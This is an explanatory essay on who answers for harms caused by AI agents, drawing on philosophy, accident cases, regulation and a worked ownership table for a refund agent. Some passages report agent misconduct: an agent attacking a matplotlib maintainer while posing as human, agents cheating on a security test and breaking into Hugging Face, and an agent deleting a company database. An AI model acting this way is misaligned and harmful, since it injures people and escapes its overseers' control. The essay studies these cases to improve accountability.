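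A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery, and runs into a child. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so Matthias does not regard them as ordinary product defects.

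In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and finds none of them a satisfactory answer. He argues that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons would be unethical.

The combined argument has three premises and a conclusion:

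1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. No person had both control and foresight over what the machine did.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. Therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The kettle refund does not fit this argument well, because anyone who knew about the overnight copy could have foreseen the loss. A step can therefore lack an owner without creating a responsibility gap.

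Suppose instead that the agent has handled refunds well for months and passed careful tests. Then it tells a customer to open her faulty kettle and repair it, and she gets an electric shock. Nobody at the shop expected the agent to give repair advice, so this case is closer to what Matthias had in mind.

### Objections to the argument

The second premise is the easiest to attack. Nobody predicted the repair advice, but anyone who gives customers access to a language model should know that it will sometimes produce dangerous answers. Foreseeing the kind of harm may be enough for responsibility, as it is for the owner of a dog that bites. Matthias grants in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate question, though it may be the one that matters for the executive.

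Another reply, from Porter's doctoral thesis, is that the people who chose to delegate a task to a machine bear one form of responsibility for unforeseen harm. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adopts Nyholm's view that supposed responsibility gaps arise within partnerships between people and machines. On this view, users and developers supervise the machine, so they share responsibility according to their roles and abilities. This works only if they can supervise in practice. A reviewer who has to approve 240 changes in a day supervises in name only, and the responsibility vacuum would remain.

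The philosopher Peter Königs challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say when they occur and why they would be bad. If the shop took an unreasonable risk with its customers' safety, the people who took it are to blame. If the risk was reasonable, the electric shock resembles other accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias himself accepts that such accidents exist. He says that when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

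Simpson and Müller (2016) make a similar reply to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They argue that the central question about autonomous weapons is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and that regulators should set standards for them. An engineer who met a sound standard would not be to blame for the rare failure that the standard allowed.

These replies shrink the gap considerably, but they depend on knowing which precautions are reasonable. Companies have far less experience with how agents fail than engineers have with how lifts fail, and a shop may not know whether 500 test conversations are enough. Until there are standards for reasonable precautions, people will disagree about whether a particular failure was due to carelessness or bad luck.

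The first premise has critics too. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites Goetze's proposal that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a machine with which they are morally entangled. Similarly, a parent might apologise and pay for a window that their child broke without warning. But a parent can owe an apology without deserving blame, so Goetze's proposal offers another way to respond to the harm but does not refute the premise.

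Daniel Tigard, who denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, questions the third premise. Holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and demanding better conduct, and he thinks some of them can extend to machines. The shop can certainly correct its agent, but it is less clear how that helps the injured customer. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent that posted an apology for attacking a software volunteer and went straight on submitting code to other projects.

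John Danaher, another philosopher, accepts that responsibility gaps can occur and argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. Whoever decides wrongs somebody, and that responsibility can be a heavy burden. Letting a machine choose could spare people some of it. The argument applies only where every option is seriously bad, so it doesn't cover routine tasks such as checking whether a kettle has been returned.

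### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think much of this debate is too narrow, because it concerns only blame. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A road crash with an automated car that nobody could individually predict or prevent |
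| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to act on it | Engineers who look only at a system's technical benefits |

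Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a culpability gap matters because people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They criticise "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think it is a false problem. They also criticise people who expect a single technical or legal tool to solve everything. For example, a more explainable model might help a doctor, but it would not help engineers who never consider who could get hurt. They prefer to design the whole system, including its people and institutions, so that it responds to human reasons and stays within human abilities.

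The kettle case is mainly a gap in active responsibility, since nobody thought it was their job to confirm the return. That gap already existed when the shop switched on the agent, long before any money was lost.

### Many hands and diffusion of responsibility

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where many people and companies contribute to one system. This problem differs from the gap that Matthias described because several contributors may be at fault, each in a small way. Suppose the order-tool firm left the date off its records, the software team noticed and told nobody, and the manager never asked how fresh the data was. Each can fairly say that the others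 could also have prevented the loss.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that an AI agent directing others has nominal authority but little access to their reasoning, while the agents below it control the operation without the wider context. In human organisations, a chain of command can settle who is ultimately responsible, but a chain of agents has no person at the top unless someone outside it takes that position.

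Diffusion of responsibility is a psychological effect in which people feel less obliged to act because others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Every student could have gone for help, so there was no responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense.

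Software may have a similar effect on the people who use it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* refers to growing evidence that using AI weakens people's sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) mentions a *Digital Society* paper on a "responsibility cascade", the gradual loss of moral responsibility as an agent's work moves from one step to the next. The paper offers a conceptual framework and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the kettle story is consistent with it. The scan was copied overnight without being questioned, the agent relied on the copy, and the reviewer would have assumed the payment was justified.

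These problems call for different remedies. Naming one person counters diffusion of responsibility, which is why it helps to point at a single bystander and tell him to call an ambulance. The problem of many hands requires an inquiry that can divide blame among the contributors. When nobody could have foreseen the harm, neither remedy will work, because nobody deserves blame.

### The crash in Tempe

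When no one can fairly be blamed for a failure, people may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a well-known case for testing the idea. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car, driving itself, struck her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over when necessary. She could brake or steer at any moment, but she had no say over the software or Uber's testing arrangements.

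The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected an imminent collision, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had designed to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

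The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras in the cars but seldom checked whether drivers were paying attention. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

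In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez's case is a less obvious form of the moral crumple zone, because she deserved some blame but took all of the criminal blame. She had the controls in front of her and a clear duty to watch, and she chose to look at a phone. But Uber had given one person the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier, and had then done little to check on her. The managers who made those decisions could foresee that a lone driver's attention would wander, and they had more power than Vasquez to do something about it.

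### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that Vasquez's position was not unusual. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as happened in Tempe, people blamed the machine less.

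The direction of the bias is not settled. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. It also cites a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. People may therefore blame one party and want another to pay.

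The mock-juror study compares how people allocate fault when the AI is an option and after it is removed. Suppose jurors assign 40% of the fault for the electric shock to the agent, 40% to the shop and 20% to the customer, because she should have known not to open a kettle. The agent has no money, so its 40% must be reassigned. If it were divided in proportion to the other shares, the shop would bear about 67% of the fault and the customer 33%. If it all went to the customer, she would bear 60% of the fault for her own injury. The researchers call this kind of shift "blame leakage" and connect it to Elish's moral crumple zone.

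How much people blame someone also depends on who else they are asked to judge. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a user and an AI, and in one version also a developer who had either ignored evaluation results for profit or never run evaluations. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, most clearly when the AI had a moderate degree of agency, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. They judged the developer much the same whether it had ignored evaluations or skipped them. People seem to divide blame among the humans they consider. An inquiry that examines only the employee who clicked "approve" may therefore blame that employee more than it would if it also examined the developer.

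All these experiments measure how people assign blame, which is weak evidence of who deserves it. But they suggest that a company should not rely on intuition to assign blame fairly after an accident.

### Answering for a decision the system made

Workers can end up in a crumple zone even when there has been no accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management, and found that the systems played three roles.

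The six doctors used AI as an assistant that flagged possible findings, and they kept the final decision. The five finance workers had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," said one banker, who had to explain the system's refusals. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologize. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the refusals failed to account for those causes, but the system gave them little way to say so.

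In the management cases, employees were expected to follow the AI's recommendation. Doing so needed no explanation, but a recruiting director said that going against it "feels like the decision that needs defending". An employee who wrongly overruled the system would therefore be more exposed to blame than one who followed a bad recommendation, which gives people a reason not to use whatever authority they have.

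Lee and colleagues call this pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. Their sample was small, and each industry largely coincided with one role, so the differences between roles could partly reflect working in banking or medicine. Most of the systems were conventional decision-support software, not language-model agents. Still, the refund agent could easily put a shop assistant in the same position as the finance workers. If she has to phone customers about refused refunds without knowing the reason, what evidence would change the result, or how to reopen a case, she can only apologise, like the loan officer.

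The reverse can also happen, when only the agent is visible. Nguyen and colleagues studied an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected the agent's code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had its own blog and social-media account and passed as a human coding specialist. For over a week, nobody could identify its operator. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

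Nguyen and colleagues tested the case against a list of 20 conditions that can make accountability impossible, and found 17 of them. The conditions came from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. One of them, "nominal responsibility", describes a person who is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene, like the refund reviewer. The count is high partly because any AI agent would meet several of the conditions, since none can be sued or learn from punishment, and partly because, as they acknowledge, they chose an unusually autonomous system. They also say that existing measures, such as clearly allocating responsibility within a company, can fix some of the conditions.

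In the matplotlib incident, the agent had a human operator throughout who could have prevented the attack, so this was probably not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. It was hard to blame anyone because the operator was hard to find, and a registered identity for the agent would have made the search easier.

### Whether naming an owner helps

Management advice increasingly recommends naming a human owner for each agent. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that governance treating agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed. The resulting article advised companies to name a human accountable for every decision and to govern the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles observes that naming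 a human is much easier than governing the whole system. A company can put a name on a form in a minute, but the employee named may not have designed the agent, and may have no way to inspect it and little power to stop it.

When an agent has no owner, people can excuse themselves by saying that the agent did it, a danger that a bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls "responsibility laundering". Contracts can instead place the responsibility on users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, which makes users responsible for the output however much the agent did by itself. Users can hardly control every step of a long run, so these terms may make them responsible for much more than they could fairly be blamed for.

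Whether a named owner becomes a crumple zone depends largely on the information and authority she is given. Suppose the shop makes the returns manager the owner of the return check before the agent starts work. It tells her that order records can be a day old, gives her access to the warehouse's scans, and lets her hold payments without asking anyone. She can also refuse the job if she thinks she cannot do it. If she accepts and then never sets up the check, she can fairly be blamed for the kettle. If the shop only adds "owner, refund agent" to her job title, it changes who will take the blame without changing the refund process.

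Fairly making one person responsible for a step also leaves other people's duties in place. The fact that the manager owned the return check would not excuse a software team that knew about the missing date and kept quiet, or a director who refused to pay for the warehouse connection. Uber's managers likewise remained responsible for how they had organised the testing, even though Vasquez had clearly accepted the job of watching the road.

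Even a well-equipped owner will sometimes face a harm that no reasonable person in her position would have foreseen. She doesn't deserve blame for it just because she was named the owner, though she may still have to explain what happened and change the process. The customer who got the electric shock would still have medical bills, and the law can require the shop to pay them without finding anyone there at fault.

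## Naming an owner in advance

Some legal systems have begun to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, and regulators in transport, finance and medicine require companies to name who will be responsible for a system before they use it. These arrangements differ in how well they assign duty, authority and capacity to the same party. Several only establish whom a victim can claim from, so the company still has to work out which of its people should have prevented the harm.

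### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first purchase, and eventually learned that the airline would not pay.

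In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

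Moffatt did not have to find out which step had failed. Moffatt only had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. Keeping the chatbot consistent with the policy page was therefore the airline's duty. The airline also had the authority to do this, since it controlled both, and the capacity, since it could easily have compared them. The decision doesn't settle who inside Air Canada should have made the comparison.

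Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada ruling was not a court decision. The ruling also rested on carelessness, so a company with evidence of thorough testing might have a better defence. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

### Ruling out the autonomous-AI defence

California has since barred one version of the airline's argument by statute. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

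The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. Suppose the customer who got an electric shock after following the refund agent's repair advice had sued in California. The shop could not argue in its defense that the agent decided on its own to give the advice. It could still argue that nobody expects repair advice from a refund agent, or that the model's developer was partly to blame.

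Companies can settle some of that argument beforehand by contract. The order-tool firm might agree to reimburse the shop for any refund based on stale data. But PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, warns that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators. A supplier may also be directly liable to the people its product affects. A US court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent.

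A user's permission may not be enough to authorise an agent's actions. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into customers' Amazon accounts, even though the customers had asked it to, because Amazon had not authorised the access. By June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, an agent's authority will depend on the platform as well as the user.

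### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Suppose the shop sells kettles in Ireland and the customer who got the shock lives there. If a court found that the agent was defective software, she could claim from the company that built it, or from the shop if the shop had presented the agent as its own product. The model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. She could recover the whole sum from any one of those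 liable, and no contract between the companies could remove that right. A court might reduce her compensation if she was at fault for opening the kettle. The shop would probably object that bad advice is information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product.

Some of the rules tie liability closely to control. A company that can still update its software cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale, and it is also liable for missing safety updates. The developer of a component is not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from its manufacturer's instructions. The court must also presume a defect if the customer makes a plausible case and the company withholds relevant evidence, unless the company proves otherwise.

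The directive leaves out most of the losses agents have caused so far. It covers injury, damage to property that is not purely for business use, and the loss of data not used professionally. PocketOS could not have claimed under it for its deleted database, and neither Moffatt's fare nor a wrongly refused refund would qualify.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties before any harm occurs. For high-risk uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to assess its risks, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to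 the conditions of ownership, because an employer could not comply by assigning oversight to a reviewer with no power to intervene.

The division works less well when a deployer changes a system's purpose. If the shop used its refund agent to screen job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties, because its decision made the system high-risk. It would have the authority to make that change but little capacity to examine the model. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate in such cases, unless that provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

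Refunds are unlikely to count as high-risk, so most of these duties would not apply to the kettle case. Even if they did, the deployer's data duty is to use relevant and sufficiently representative inputs, as far as it controls them, and a day-old record of the right order might meet that standard. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like recruitment.

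### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard would first ask whether anyone can answer for the agent at all. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their "canine agentic framework", which draws on medieval English law. The law treated most domestic dogs as safe, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated wild foxes and had wolves killed. These categories were practical ways to manage risk, and the group proposes similar ones for AI.

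| | A person or organisation can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot for business owners | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

New York's chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city is still responsible for them under the Harvard scheme, just as the owner of a small dog is responsible for what the dog does.

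The refund agent also counts as a Pomeranian, at least while it can pay no more than £100 at a time. If it had access to the company's main bank account, it would be closer to a pit bull, even though the model would be the same. A regulator using this scheme would therefore have to look at an agent's tools as well as its model.

The scheme also combines two properties that don't always occur together. "Domestication" refers to how responsive a model is to whoever uses it, while the columns of the table concern whether somebody can answer for it. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Farrar presents this as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was easy to identify. It lacked control of its agents. There is a good argument for treating a developer whose agents escape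 as still their owner, like the owner of a dog that slips its lead.

Sorting agents this way would help a victim find a defendant, but it would not reveal an unowned step inside the organisation in charge of the agent. The trouble in the kettle case came from such a step.

### How a self-driving car hands back control

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and lets responsibility for driving pass from one party to another during a journey. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. It must show that it has the competence and money to do so, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation.

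Suppose a woman lets her car drive itself along a motorway, and the car approaches roadworks that it is not authorised to handle. It has to issue a transition demand, a signal that she must take over within a set period, here 20 seconds. This and the other times below are invented.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | She switches on the self-driving feature | She does until this moment, then the company |
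| 08:40:00 | The car demands that she take over, using sound and a vibrating seat | The company |
| 08:40:00 to 08:40:20 | The car keeps driving safely and legally while she prepares | The company |
| 08:40:12 | She takes the wheel | She does |
| 08:40:20, if she has not taken it | The period ends, and the car has to cope safely, perhaps by stopping with its hazard lights on | She loses her immunity, and the company still answers for how the car copes |

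While the car drives, she must still be fit to drive and able to notice the demand, and she remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Under the Act, a car does not count as driving itself if somebody has to watch the road ready to intervene at once, as Rafaela Vasquez's job in Tempe required. A company therefore can't get authorisation for a system that depends on such a person. The Act also restricts the marketing of driver-assistance features as self-driving.

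The weak point is still the person's capacity to take over, because 20 seconds may be too short for someone who has been reading. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Understanding the traffic also takes longer than taking the wheel. As of June 2025, the government planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how the rules work on ordinary roads.

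The shop could use the same principle when the agent passes a doubtful refund to a clerk. The agent holds the payment until the clerk accepts the case. If she doesn't accept it within one working day, the case goes to the returns manager and the payment stays on hold. The case therefore always has a named owner, and a missing reply never counts as approval.

### Named people in finance and medicine

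Authorising a company does not determine who inside it must act. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to specify this. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the managers' responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for the area where it happened, but only if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

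Regulators have already applied the regime to a technology failure that began with a supplier. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Abarca would be a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he had a defined duty and a senior position and could have demanded better evidence before the move. A shop's software lead who accepted the order-tool firm's word that its data was "current" would be making a smaller version of the same mistake.

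In a 2020 evaluation by the regulator, a large majority of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were describing their own conduct to the regulator that supervises them, and there was no comparison group to show how many failures the regime prevented.

Medicine assigns several owners to one decision. A doctor who follows an AI system's suggestion remains professionally responsible for the treatment. In England, a patient harmed by negligence in a National Health Service (NHS) hospital normally claims from the hospital trust, so compensation doesn't depend on the doctor's wealth. NHS safety standards also require both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it to appoint a clinical safety officer. This officer must be a registered clinician and oversees a log of known hazards.

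These roles suit different steps because the people in them see different information. Suppose a system that reads chest X-rays misses more tumours in images from an old scanner. A radiologist looking at one image can overrule the system but cannot see its error rate. The hospital's safety officer can compare hundreds of results, so the officer should own the step of finding such patterns. If the officer finds one but cannot restrict the system's use, the hospital has assigned the duty without the authority to act on it.

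### Singapore's framework and its cases

Singapore has a framework that applies similar ideas to AI agents in any kind of business. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the country's digital minister launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA, which wrote the framework, has since added examples from companies.

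PwC Singapore shows how an organisation can name owners for parts of a job. It uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A use-case owner is accountable for the responsible use of the system and for making sure people oversee it. A risk team advises on controls, the technical team builds and monitors the system, and the employees who use a draft check and approve it. PwC also made the technical team responsible for noticing when the underlying model changes, a task that could easily have been left without an owner.

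IMDA recommends giving agents narrow, temporary access that is no greater than that of the person who grants it. It prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt. Aquino's *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026), from IBM, opens with the deletion at PocketOS. A key limited to web domains would have prevented that deletion. IMDA also wants each agent's identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent works only if the chain of supervising agents ends with a person.

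Dayos, the company that lets an agent close routine IT tickets alone, has two stricter tiers. In the middle tier, 30% of tickets, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

Confirmation helps only if the person confirming can tell a good action from a bad one. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, since a low rate or quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping, though they may also mean that the agent is usually right. The shop could learn more by adding a few test refunds for missing goods to the reviewer's queue and counting how many she stops. IMDA also recommends that software block an action by default when nobody is available to approve it.

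The published cases offer little evidence that these measures reduce failures. Dayos reports that its agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra, a compliance-software company, reports that its agents cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither figure measures whether errors fell after a company named owners or narrowed permissions. Better evidence comes from the hard limit on commands in Heng's experiment and from the hospital handoffs, but each covers only part of what the framework recommends.

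### What the experts disagreed about

Most of the experts on the MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group panel agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers, but SmarterArticles reports that only 17% (five people) agreed strongly. Another 10% (three people) were neutral, and 17% (five people) disagreed or strongly disagreed.

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who was in the majority, argued that a system can be autonomous in the engineering sense without being morally or legally autonomous. He feared that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement because he thought governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents this way. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would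 not treat agents this way for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. When a company designs controls, it is prudent to treat the agent as an autonomous decision maker that will act unpredictably. The company can still hold people accountable for the results. The dispute matters more if a company wants the agent to replace a person as the owner, because an agent can't bear the consequences.

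The organisers advise naming a human owner for each decision an agent makes. When an agent makes hundreds of decisions an hour, this works only if one person can own many of them at once.

### Owning a batch

Companies often use a RACI chart to list who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Deloitte points out that such charts assume that authority stays fixed, whereas work with agents needs rules for overriding and escalating decisions. A chart also needs a list of tasks, and an agent can add steps that nobody listed.

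A company can instead name an owner for a batch of work, with limits on the batch and a test of its results. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company described in IMDA's framework, does something like this with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense rules, and the maximum total transfer. Protected hardware blocks and logs any action outside those terms, so the director does not need to predict or approve each step.

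But the hardware compares the agent's actions with what the director declared. If the declared rate is out of date, the agent can underpay everyone without breaking a limit. The owner of a batch therefore also needs to check the result without relying on the agent's inputs, such as by comparing refunds with what is on the warehouse shelves.

How often to check depends on how much the owner is prepared to lose. With a cap on daily payments, the most that can go out before somebody compares the refunds with the stock is

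maximum exposure = daily cap × days between checks

At £2,000 a day, a monthly check exposes the shop to about £60,000 of bad refunds and a daily check to £2,000. Checks like these let someone own outcomes that can be counted, but somebody would have to read a sample of conversations to discover that the agent had been giving dangerous repair advice.

### An ownership table for the refund agent

The shop could divide the steps of the refund process among owners who ultimately answer to the finance director. Because they answer to her, she would own none of the steps herself.

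| Step | Owner | What the owner can do | What the owner can see | When the owner has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what counts as a return | Returns manager | Change the refund policy | Complaints, losses and legal advice | Quarterly review with the finance director |
| Confirm the goods before payment | Warehouse manager | Hold any refund, with priority over the agent | Live scans and the shelves | Whenever a refund and the stock disagree |
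| Give the agent current, dated records | Software lead | Change or disconnect the order tool | Refresh times and the supplier's contract | Monthly report on records that arrived late |
| Keep permissions narrow | Software lead | Issue, restrict and cancel keys | Every live key and the limits the returns manager signed | Monthly review with the finance director |
| Approve unusual actions, such as vouchers or refunds above £100 | Returns manager, or a named deputy when she is away | Approve, refuse or ask for more evidence | The customer's messages and the live scan | Regular tests with planted bad cases |
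| Compare each day's refunds with the stock | Stock controller | Suspend all payments | Refunds, scans and bank records | The next morning |
| Read a sample of conversations | Customer service manager | Block a topic and contact affected customers | Full conversations, including repair advice | Weekly report to the returns manager |
| Correct wrongful refusals | Customer service manager | Reopen a case and pay what the customer is owed | The reason for the refusal and the live scan | Whenever a customer appeals |
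| Test a new model or new instructions | Software lead | Delay or reverse the change | Results on old cases, including records with no date | Before each release |

The agent does much of this work but owns none of it. In a small shop, one person can hold several rows if she has time for them. Each owner should restate the duty in their own words and be free to refuse it, because a row the warehouse manager has never read is no better than the memo about who "takes over refunds". The software lead also has to build the warehouse's confirmation into the payment tool so the agent can't skip it.

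With this arrangement, the kettle refund stops on Tuesday afternoon because the payment tool requires a confirmed scan and the live record shows none. The case goes to the returns manager, who asks the customer for her postal receipt.

If the customer had written on Monday, the mistaken scan would still have been in the live record and the agent would have paid. The stock controller would find the error on Tuesday only if her comparison covered corrections to earlier scans as well as new scans. The shop might still lose £60, but the warehouse manager would have to explain the bad scan and could decide whether scanning every parcel twice would cost more than occasionally losing a kettle.
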